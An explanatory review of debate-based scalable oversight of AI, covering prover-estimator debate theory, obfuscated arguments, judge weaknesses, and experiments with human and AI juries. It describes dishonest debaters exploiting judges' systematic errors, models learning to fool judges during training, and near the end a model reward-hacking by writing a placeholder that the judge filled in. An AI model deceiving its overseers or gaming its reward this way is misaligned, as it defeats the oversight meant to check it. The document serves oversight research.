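The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so an estimator caught late in the debate loses more than it could have gained by lying earlier.

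#### One round with numbers

Suppose the claim is that a medicine lowers blood pressure. Both sides accept that this is true if at least two of three trials are sound, and in fact all three are. The prover answers yes. The rewards have weights of 0.44, 0.67 and 1, each 1.5 times the last.

An honest estimator would give the claim a probability of 100%, but a dishonest one gives it 40%. The prover replies that this is too low and splits the claim into the three trials.

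The dishonest estimator can now start telling the truth and say that each trial is certainly sound, which contradicts its earlier figure. Or it can stay consistent by saying there is a 40% chance that all three trials are sound and a 60% chance that exactly two are flawed, with each pair equally likely. This gives each trial a 60% chance of being sound. The prover then picks one trial and says that 60% is too low, and the judge confirms that the trial is sound.

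| Average payment to the prover | Honest estimator | Lies, then tells the truth | Lies throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the first answer (weight 0.44) | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| For inconsistency (weight 0.67) | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| For the judge's verdict (weight 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The estimator saves 0.27 at the start by lying, but loses 0.40 later. Its best strategy is therefore to be honest.

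#### The same protocol against an obfuscated argument

Suppose the prover defends the false claim F with the 1,024 statements. The estimator gives F a 0% probability of being true. It gives each half of the argument 50%, since one half must contain the error and it can't identify which. In the next round, the chosen half is split in two, and the estimator gives each part 75%. After ten rounds, it gives the last statement a probability of 1,023 in 1,024.

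These figures are consistent throughout, so the prover gains nothing from the checks along the way. At the end, it can claim that the estimator's last probability was too low. It will be right 1,023 times out of 1,024 and gain 1/1,024 each time. In the remaining case, the judge finds the false statement and the prover loses 1,023/1,024, so its average gain is zero. The estimator defeats the argument without locating the flaw, because its probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty.

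But a dishonest estimator could give exactly the same figures for a true argument of the same form. The prover would know that every statement was correct, but could show only that the final estimate was too low by 1/1,024, or about 0.001. If the rewards again rise by a factor of 1.5, an honest estimator would have given the prover about 0.012 at the start, so the estimator does better by rejecting the true argument.

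### What stability requires

To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each part by at most a small amount ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε. In the example with three sound trials, ρ is 1.5. Since the estimator was wrong by 60 percentage points about the medicine, it had to be wrong by at least 40 points about at least one trial, and the prover could expose that error.

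Li and colleagues give examples of how much ρ can vary. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it:

- If about two-thirds of the papers support it, ρ is about 4, because an error has to affect many papers before it changes the result.
- If 50 of the 99 support it, ρ is 50. A single mistaken paper would reverse the majority.
- If the claim requires all 99 papers to be right, ρ is 99.

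The definition has to allow for every way the parts might be related. If three trials each had an independent 60% chance of being sound, at least two would be sound 64.8% of the time. The dishonest estimator lowered this figure to 40% by claiming that flaws came in pairs.

The first version of the paper measured changes in each part's probability given the truth of the earlier parts, which made its main theorem incorrect. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version instead limits changes in each part's overall probability.

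### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose each claim splits into *q* parts, the debate lasts *d* rounds and the question has length *n*. The corrected theorem has two halves:

- Completeness: if the prover can correctly answer every claim that comes up, and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.
- Soundness: for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below *P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *P* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small allowance for error. The estimator needs a circuit whose size grows in proportion to *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η², and it can call on the prover's own abilities at each step.

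Together, these mean that a prover gets a higher reward by being right. In the equilibrium considered, the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator adapts to it. If each condition for completeness holds on all but a share ε of questions, the prover at this equilibrium is wrong on less than 5ε of them, or less than 5% when ε is 1%.

The amount of computation the estimator needs limits how finely the prover can split a claim. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The rewards also shrink quickly as ρ or the number of rounds rises, so an argument can satisfy the definition and still produce rewards too weak to train on.

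Completeness also requires the prover to be able to determine whether the smaller claims are true. Irving explained in a comment on the protocol that stability alone is not enough. A prover could use algebra to rewrite almost any problem so that much independent evidence supported the answer, but it might be unable to determine whether the resulting claims were true.

#### How the estimator learns what it needs to know

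The proof of soundness builds the estimator in stages. At first, the estimator treats every combination of true and false parts as equally likely. The proof then checks whether any test simple enough for the prover to use can tell the estimates from the truth. If one can, the proof adjusts the estimator's probabilities to pass that test and checks for another. Each adjustment makes measurable progress, so the process must stop after a limited number of them. At that point the prover cannot find any pattern in the estimator's mistakes to exploit.

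Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it only to prove that a suitable estimator exists and is not much larger than the prover. Training would have to find one by other means.

#### Where stable arguments might come from

A prover can make an argument more stable by giving several independent reasons for each claim and accepting the claim if most of them hold. But the judge then has to know that the reasons are independent. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

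A short forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out how serious the difficulty could be. Suppose each source is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 101 sources will almost never be wrong. If all the sources rely on the same faulty dataset, they are wrong together, and the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. Each source has the same error rate in both cases, so checking them one at a time won't reveal the difference. If the correlation between errors is even 0.01, an unlimited number of sources is worth no more than 100 independent ones. Its author describes the post as unchecked, but these calculations are standard statistics.

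### How much has the protocol solved?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve the soundness half of the problem in theory. Under their protocol, a prover can no longer gain from a false argument just because nobody can find its flaw. This result doesn't require arguments to be stable, so the protocol would be safe to use even when nobody knows whether an argument is stable. However, it rejects true arguments that are too unstable, even when both debaters know they are correct.

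Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum, where it led to a disagreement. Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading".

Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, questioned this. He expected most people who knew about obfuscated arguments to learn something significant from the result, unless they already saw the problem as one of completeness. He asked whether Barnes's real concern was that the proof shows only that a good estimator exists.

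Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. The 2020 post asked how to tell a certain kind of honest argument from a dishonest one, and a judge could always ensure soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

Barnes is right about those examples. The honest physics arguments were long and relied on many steps, and the protocol rejects arguments of that kind. But ignoring suspicious arguments is harder than it sounds, because the judge would first have to recognise them. The protocol instead gives the prover a reason to look for a more robust argument, which is an advance if such arguments usually exist.

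Whether they do is an empirical question, and the two sides agree on this more than on the theorem. Barnes thought her honest debaters might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence, and that her 2020 recipe for obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim. But she also pointed to a case Christiano suggested, in which a model learns to translate a language from unlabelled text and may have no compact argument for why a translation is correct. Pfau proposed testing this with debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the judge can't see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from their sense of which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

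Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Barnes suggested that experiments could detect the problem if they used well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and if the standard were getting the right answer very reliably rather than beating some alternative by a statistically significant margin.

#### A later protocol and its limit

The newer protocol by Li and colleagues replaces the estimator's probabilities with a simpler choice. The critic can win immediately by showing that the prover's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, it picks a part at random, favoring parts that matter more to the conclusion.

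For example, suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must fail to support it, so a critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false statement. If the debate continues this way for five rounds, the critic has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching the prover. A critic that had to search every branch would have to check 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final claims.

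Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible. If ρ is at least 4 at every step and the final claims are all different, any method that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 819 human judgments in the worst case, including any that an honest critic uses to prepare. Giving the critic more computing power doesn't lower this minimum, because the limit comes from how much there is to check.

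### An attempt to train the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026), students at Harvard, tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They started each debate with the claim that a particular answer to a reading-comprehension question from QuALITY was correct. The prover and estimator were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. Much larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, acted as the judge and voted several times on whether a claim was true.

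Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each starting claim in every batch. The estimator updated in every iteration and learned to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. The prover updated once every five iterations and was rewarded for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. Updating the estimator more often follows the theory, in which the estimator adapts to a prover that has already committed to a strategy.

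Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the errors in its probabilities fluctuated without a clear downward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models assign to the same text. Runs with models of three billion and eight billion parameters gave similarly noisy results.

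In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the prover's first smaller claim did not represent the original claim, and the second was not directly related to the first. The estimator's probabilities were all near 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. In their view, the incentives that favour honesty at equilibrium do not give models trained by reinforcement learning a usable path towards it.

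The experiment provides little support for this conclusion. The prover in the main run was updated only once every five iterations, at most 20 times in total. Guan and Hou also write that the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative equilibria, but the prover had barely changed, so it had not learned to exploit anything. A simpler explanation is that the models were too weak to break a question about a long passage into sensible parts, so there was little good behaviour for training to reinforce. The larger runs do not rule this out, because the eight-billion-parameter model trained for only 120 iterations, which took four days.

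The set-up also left out much of the problem the protocol is meant to solve. The judge labelled the smaller claims used to train the estimator, whereas in the theory people judge only the last one. An argument isn't obfuscated if a judge can label every part of it. The debates were short, and Guan and Hou did not plant hidden flaws or measure how often they occurred. They planned to compare the protocol with direct answering and ordinary debate, but they report no results for either. Their paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the corrected theorem, but the correction matters little here because they never measured whether the prover's arguments were stable.

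Their broader concern is still reasonable. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one, and the rewards can be very small. Two months later, Kenton and colleagues improved a model's answers with a simpler form of debate, but they used a much more capable model and needed only one short critique per solution. Nobody has yet trained a model that capable in prover-estimator debate.

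Guan and Hou suggest a sensible order for further tests. Researchers would first confirm that the judge's labels are reliable and that the prover can produce coherent parts without training. They would then train the estimator alone until its probabilities were accurate, and only then train the two models together. Finally, they would test the trained models on long arguments with hidden flaws.

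## How weak or biased a judge can be

In most debate protocols, the judge rules on one small claim at the end, and the ruling can be wrong. Taking several votes removes most random errors, since a judge who misreads a line through tiredness will probably read it correctly the next time. Systematic errors matter more, because a judge who holds a false belief gives the same wrong ruling every time.

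Suppose two judges are each wrong 10% of the time. One has a 10% chance of a mistake on every vote, while the other is always right about 90% of claims and always wrong about the rest.

| Chance of a wrong verdict | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| One vote on a typical claim | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of nine votes on a typical claim | 0.09% | 10% |
| Majority of nine votes on a claim the judge always gets wrong | – | 100% |

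A trained debater can learn to target the claims in the last row. Suppose a dishonest proposer can defend a false answer in 20 ways, each relying on a different false step. If the second judge has a one in ten chance of being wrong about each step, at least one of the 20 has an 88% chance of fooling it. The eight votes per debate in Google DeepMind's training experiment therefore protected mainly against random errors.

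Real judges' errors follow patterns. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong side. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of them the judge made a logical mistake, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the interpretation that supported its answer. Elasky and colleagues found that judges also tended to err by accepting wrong answers. This kind of error made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and format.

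### Letting the critic overrule some human answers

One response is to design a debate that tolerates a limited number of wrong human answers. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. He lets the critic mark up to that share of questions and, if the debate reaches one of them, replace the human answer with any other.

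An honest critic can use this power to correct a human error that the proposer is exploiting, but a dishonest one can use it to overturn correct answers. An honest proposer therefore needs an argument that still works when any fraction ε of the answers are wrong. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when such an argument exists. A true claim that depends on a single judgment may lose, as it may under the stability requirement in prover-estimator debate.

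It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring the share that people answer correctly. People might correctly answer 99% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer every debate towards strange questions from the other 1%. Developers could instead count only the questions that trained debaters raise. They can observe those questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

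Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, raised the opposite worry: the questions relevant to any one dispute may be such a tiny fraction of all questions that the critic could mark every one of them, and the proposer could never win. He also asked how anyone could measure ε without an answer key. Irving suggested comparing ordinary answers with those of larger expert teams that have more time. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the debates stop making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving was not enthusiastic about this option, which bases the limit on competitiveness rather than safety.

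The protocol is also hard to run because a full list of marked questions would be too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of the critic at the start, checking on a sample of questions that it doesn't mark too many, and then asking it about each question as it comes up. The frozen copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began.

### Why a diverse jury might help

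Another approach is to use several judges with different weaknesses. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. They say a jury has to be reliable on the claims an adversary could steer the debate towards, not just accurate on average.

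The earlier example shows how much a jury could help. Each juror is always wrong about a tenth of claims, and the proposer has 20 ways to defend its false answer.

| Jury, deciding by majority | Wrong about a typical claim | At least one of 20 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 88% |
| Three judges with unrelated errors | 2.8% | 43% |
| Seven judges with unrelated errors | 0.27% | 5% |
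| Seven judges with identical errors | 10% | 88% |

The calculation assumes that the jurors' errors are unrelated and that each juror is usually right. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right even less often, 35% of the time. Even if both assumptions hold, a jury makes judge hacking harder but doesn't rule it out. With 1,000 ways to defend a false answer, the proposer would have a 93% chance of finding one that fooled the seven independent judges.

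### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested debate and juries in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false one is that the government funded early research but gave up because such flights were not viable.

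Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each person judged only one exchange, choosing a statement before and after it. The study covered 507 human judgments. The group sizes below are inferred from the published percentages and add up to 493 people, so they may be slightly off.

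| Procedure | Size | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
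| Majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The gains in the first row and the two voting rows were statistically significant, and consultancy brought no gain. But 57.6% is not far above guessing, and with 92 people, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain could have come from people who guessed badly at first and then guessed again. The debate group's final score was 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, with an interval of roughly −6 to 24.

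The debates could also have raised accuracy just by making people more willing to believe in scientific achievements. In the published examples, the true side always holds that scientists have achieved something or are making progress towards it, and the false side denies this. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the subjects checked them. The questions also required knowledge of facts, not long chains of reasoning.

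#### What voting added

In a weighted vote, confident people count for more. If two people choose the false statement with confidence scores of 40 and 45, and a third chooses the true one with a score of 95, the true statement wins by 95 to 85. Weighting helps only if confident people are more often right, as they were here. Among people who judged a debate alone or before a discussion, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

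The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% reflects both the debate and the vote. Carro and colleagues formed the groups by combining judgments they had already collected. Since 61.3% of individuals in the same data were right after a debate, weighted voting seems to have added about 4 points and simple voting about 1. Discussing the question added almost nothing after people had read the debate.

### People with strong opinions

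People may be harder to correct on subjects they already care about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged claims from a set of 121, including one that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. The AI debaters, both copies of GPT-4o, could cite sources and take questions from the judges.

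| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report that its advantage over consultancy was much larger for the mainstream group (15.2 points, against 4.7 for sceptics), but this was because consultancy made that group less accurate. Only 49% of the people in it who started with the right answer kept it when a consultant argued for a wrong one. The consultant again argued for a randomly assigned side, which favours debate in the comparison.

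The gain was smaller than the 16 points in the first row of the October experiment, but Rahman and colleagues' judges started at 63%, compared with 41% in that row. Their evidence is stronger in one respect because it comes from 448 debate sessions, although each person judged several claims. Both studies suggest that debate can correct some people who begin with a false belief, but neither trained the debaters to exploit that belief. In the detective experiment by Liu and colleagues, even untrained debaters swayed people's verdicts with rhetorical tricks.

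### AI judges and AI panels

Results for AI judges in the October experiment depended on the model:

| AI judge, with no assigned beliefs | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Most of these models probably had the facts already, so debate could add little.

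The researchers also tried to imitate biased people by prompting models to hold a general belief. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4 the false belief, it was right 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% afterwards, so the debate seems to have strengthened that belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested with both true and false beliefs, improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if given good reasons. Rahman and colleagues had more success with assigned beliefs. They gave GPT-4o personas based on their human judges, and it was right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 69.8% without a persona.

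Panels of AI judges bring little benefit when the members make the same mistakes. In the October experiment, neither voting among three copies of Claude nor expanding the panel to seven significantly improved accuracy. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to switch to the majority's answer, and those who were right switched more often than those who were wrong. In panels of different models with different personas, judges who were wrong switched more often, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels varied both the model and the persona, so it is unclear which helped.

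Judges built on different models can still make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), an evaluation of small language models as judges, the strongest judges shared most of their errors. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, which cost a third as much.

The way a panel combines its scores also matters. *RoPoLL*, a theoretical and experimental study of AI juries, shows that one faulty judge can distort an ordinary average without limit. If four judges give scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3 and a fifth gives 100, the average is 22, while the median is still 3. The study proposes a more robust average that can tolerate faults in up to half the panel, though this method can't correct an error that most of the judges share.

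### The judge's ability and the gap in strength

A judge could fail because it is weak in absolute terms or because it is much weaker than the models it judges. Which of these is the cause affects how developers should choose judges as AI systems improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues, studied the question with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11.

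Engels and colleagues had language models debate and judge 20 questions from each of four sets. They gave each model one rating for debating and another for judging, then compared both with a public rating of its general ability. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at getting judges to accept the wrong side. The researchers expected this because the two debaters cancel each other out. Results were similar on two other sets, but on the last, general ability made little difference to performance in either role.

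The fitted trends also predict how often oversight would succeed as the gap in general ability grows. At a gap of 400 points, predicted success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, which involved catching a liar, finding malicious code and stopping a simulated AI escape. But a debate judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, and the prediction for debate falls towards that level as the gap grows.

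This prediction goes beyond the data, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The researchers also told the debaters which side to take and assumed they would argue honestly against each other instead of working together to deceive the judge.

#### How quickly training fools a judge

Wang's October 2026 experiment addressed the same question during training, without a critic. It paired two small models with eight judges in 12 combinations. Wang measured how far each judge had been fooled on a scale from 0 (it accepted wrong answers no more often than at the start) to 1 (it accepted every wrong answer).

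If the gap in strength set the pace, a model should take longer to fool a judge that is further ahead of it. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this:

| Model in training | Judge | Judge's size relative to the model | Steps until the score reached 0.5 | Score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 3B | 6.3 times | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 times | 90 | 0.41 |
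| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.1 times | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 3B | 2.0 times | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner and more thoroughly. A judge's initial skill at scoring correct answers above wrong ones predicted how far it would be fooled better than the gap did. Across the 12 combinations, this skill correlated at −0.69 with the late score, compared with −0.30 for the gap.

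Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of how well it did. Against the same small model, judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with scores of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). Even the best of them went from accepting 16% of wrong answers at the start to accepting 47% late in training.

Wang warns that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. The experiment also provides little evidence about the case that matters most for oversight, a judge weaker than the model it scores. Only one judge was smaller than its model, and it could solve the problems about as well as the model could. It was fooled no sooner than a larger judge of similar skill, but both ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, so any further effect of the size gap would have been hard to see. The judges answered with a single word and had no chance to reason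 first.

### People, older models and panels as judges

Human judges can have knowledge that AI systems lack. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias* (2026), reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods succeed. They found that such knowledge probably explained part of the human evaluators' success, and they expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. Human judges are also slow, although the theory of Debate Query Complexity suggests that a judge might need to read only a small part of each debate.

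A developer could save human effort by using only the verdicts people give with high confidence. In the October experiment, this would have raised accuracy to 75% but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. It would also give debaters a reason to make judges feel confident, which could weaken the link between confidence and accuracy during training.

An older AI model is a cheaper judge, and Wang's results suggest choosing one by testing how well it tells right answers from wrong ones rather than by its size. A developer would also have to keep testing it during training. The debate's format can make up for some of the judge's weakness. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, a rebuttal from the proposer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

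The evidence favours panels whose judges come from different sources and vote separately. It would also make sense to leave one judge's scores out of the reward. If the judges used in training accept more and more answers while this outside judge does not, the model is probably learning tricks that work only on the judges it trains against. When Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges, its scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, which means many of those tricks did not work on it. An outside judge would still miss any error it shares with the others, and a developer who changes the training whenever it flags a problem will gradually select for models that fool it too.

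## Which questions these methods can cover

The debate training described so far used questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics or programming. Known answers let researchers see whether a model is improving or only fooling its judge. But a developer who has the answers doesn't need debate because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, the developer could simply reward the model for matching them. Better oversight matters most for tasks such as open-ended research, summaries of very long documents and trade-offs between values. Kenton and colleagues think the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to such tasks.

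Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. A critic can point to a wrong step in algebra, however confidently the proposer presents it. A judge reading a policy report has less to check against, so Kenton and colleagues expect flattering or plausible arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones there. In their experiment, skill at winning the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. If it also carries over to new subjects, a model trained on mathematics could already be good at persuasion when it starts work on policy questions.

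Questions without an answer key are also common. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56% of real-world language model use is open-ended, such as writing, advice and explanation. Yet *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey of self-play training in general, found that most studies cover only subjects where a program can check the answer.

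### What the judge can rely on

Every debate ends with something the judge has to decide without further argument. The basis for that decision depends on the kind of question, and so does the support for these methods.

| Basis for the judge's decision | Example | Evidence from training | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact check | Does this proof pass in Lean? | Strong, with no need for debate | Guarantees for every answer that passes |
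| Small steps a person can check | Is this written solution correct? | Debate helped on competition mathematics with an AI judge | Several theorems about debate |
| Knowledge learned from examples | Will this new molecule damage the liver? | None for debate | None for debate |
| Taste or values | Is this a good story? Who should get a scarce drug? | Related methods improved writing, but nobody has trained debaters on values | Debate can at best reproduce people's own judgments |
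| Results that come later | Will this research plan work? | One partial test, using published papers | Only where both sides agree how the evidence combines |

Many real questions belong in several rows. A plan for a drug trial includes calculations anyone can check, a forecast of side effects, and a decision about how much risk patients should bear.

### Exact checks and small steps

When a program can check the whole answer, as with a machine-checked proof, developers can train the prover without also training a verifier. Prover-verifier games have been useful on these questions mainly as practice. Developers hope the model will keep writing checkable solutions when there is no answer key.

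The case for debate is strongest for questions that people can break into small steps. Doubly-efficient debate covers these questions in theory. Google DeepMind's experiment provides evidence from training, although its judge was an AI model and all its questions were mathematical.

*RLAC* (2025) extends a similar idea to ordinary prose. A critic reads a text, picks the requirement that the text is most likely to fail, and sends that one point to an outside check. In a biography containing 30 facts, the critic might pick a doubtful date of birth, and the checker would look up only that. The writer and critic train together. The method outperformed its competitors on factual writing and on code while needing much less checking. This is close to the theory, in which the critic leads the judge to the step that matters. But the method can only improve qualities that the outside check can test,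 so a biography could pass on every fact and still give a misleading impression of its subject.

### Knowledge that nobody can spell out

A model trained on records of millions of molecules might predict that a new one will damage the liver. The prediction could be very reliable even if the model can't produce a chain of reasons for it, because it rests on faint patterns across all those records. The judge in a debate about it would have no small step to check.

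Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that the arguments people can verify through debate may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters. They believe many important decisions can't rest on arguments that small or robust. For those decisions, people would have to trust what the model had learned from its data. One approach they were exploring, "learning the prior", aims to make that trust more reasonable by checking the background beliefs a model uses when it generalises.

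A track record is the simplest substitute for an argument. If a model was right about 950 of the last 1,000 molecules, a judge has good reason to believe it about the next one, provided that molecule is similar to the earlier ones. Debaters could argue about whether it is similar, but nobody has trained them to do so, and nobody has proved that the honest side would win.

Buhl and colleagues are more worried about the reverse problem, a false claim with a convincing step-by-step argument. A debater could use a word in two senses. For example, "safe" could mean harmless to mice in one part of the argument and harmless to people in another. A judge who sees only the last claim in one part would not notice. Cross-examination can expose this trick because the judge can compare what a debater says in different places. Prover-estimator debate lacks this safeguard, and Buhl and colleagues hope someone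 will combine it with cross-examination.

### Taste and values

Several teams trained models on open-ended writing in 2026, but none used debate in which two rivals compete for a judge's verdict.

Motwani and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write several stories for a prompt. A frozen copy of the same model compared the stories in pairs, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. At first the copy judged by one criterion. Every 100 steps the researchers added another, which counted for half the reward while the earlier criteria shared the other half. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and the model was still improving after 1,000 steps. When the researchers instead used a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, the reward kept rising but the stories soon stopped improving.

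This contrasts with Google DeepMind's result on mathematics, where a model learned to fool its judge faster when the judge compared solutions in pairs. The changing criteria may explain the difference, but the task may matter too. Preferring one story to another is close to judging it better, while the more appealing of two mathematical solutions can easily be the wrong one.

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic and a writer together on creative writing and research reports. The critic acts as an editor rather than an opponent. An AI judge rewards it when it identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on the advice, and that aspect of the text improves. The writer's score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks graded by a model, rose from 72.33 to 76.72. An eight-billion-parameter critic trained this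 way gave more useful advice than a 120-billion-parameter model without this training. No person graded the results, so some of the gain could reflect what AI judges score highly rather than better writing.

A third approach turns the task into a game with a known answer. In *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026), players produce open-ended work while one of them is secretly a "spy" with different information, and the others try to identify the spy. The rules determine who won, so no judge has to rate the work. The reward is useful only if doing the task well is the best way to win.

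These results make it more plausible that training can work without an answer key. They provide less evidence about oversight, because most people can recognise a good story even if they can't write one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* uses writing as its example of a task that has no clear criteria but is easy to supervise. Debate, however, is meant for tasks where people's judgment is wrong in consistent ways.

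Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgments from their proposal. The theorems about debate take people's judgments as given, so at best a debate shows what people would conclude if they considered every argument. Their institution, UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), posted a version of the paper on a forum, where one commenter distinguished two kinds of hard question. Some have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find. The commenter thinks others, including much of ethics, have no such answer, and people have to decide what they want by weighing their intuitions against each other. On this view, debate could help with the first kind, but the second is a separate problem.

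### Forecasts and research plans

A forecast can be checked only once the outcome is known. If a model recommends a ten-year research programme, its developer can't wait ten years to decide how to reward the recommendation.

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) avoided the wait in *Debate as Reward* by using finished research. They took papers accepted by a machine learning conference, extracted the question each paper addressed, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose a method for answering it. Two AI analysts discussed whether the proposal matched the method in the paper's abstract, and a third model gave a reward of 1 or 0. Human experts rated the trained model's ideas as more novel, feasible and effective than those of competing systems.

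During development, the model learned to cheat by writing a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of proposing an idea. The judge, which had access to the abstract, filled in the missing idea as it reasoned, compared its own idea with the abstract and gave full marks because the two matched.

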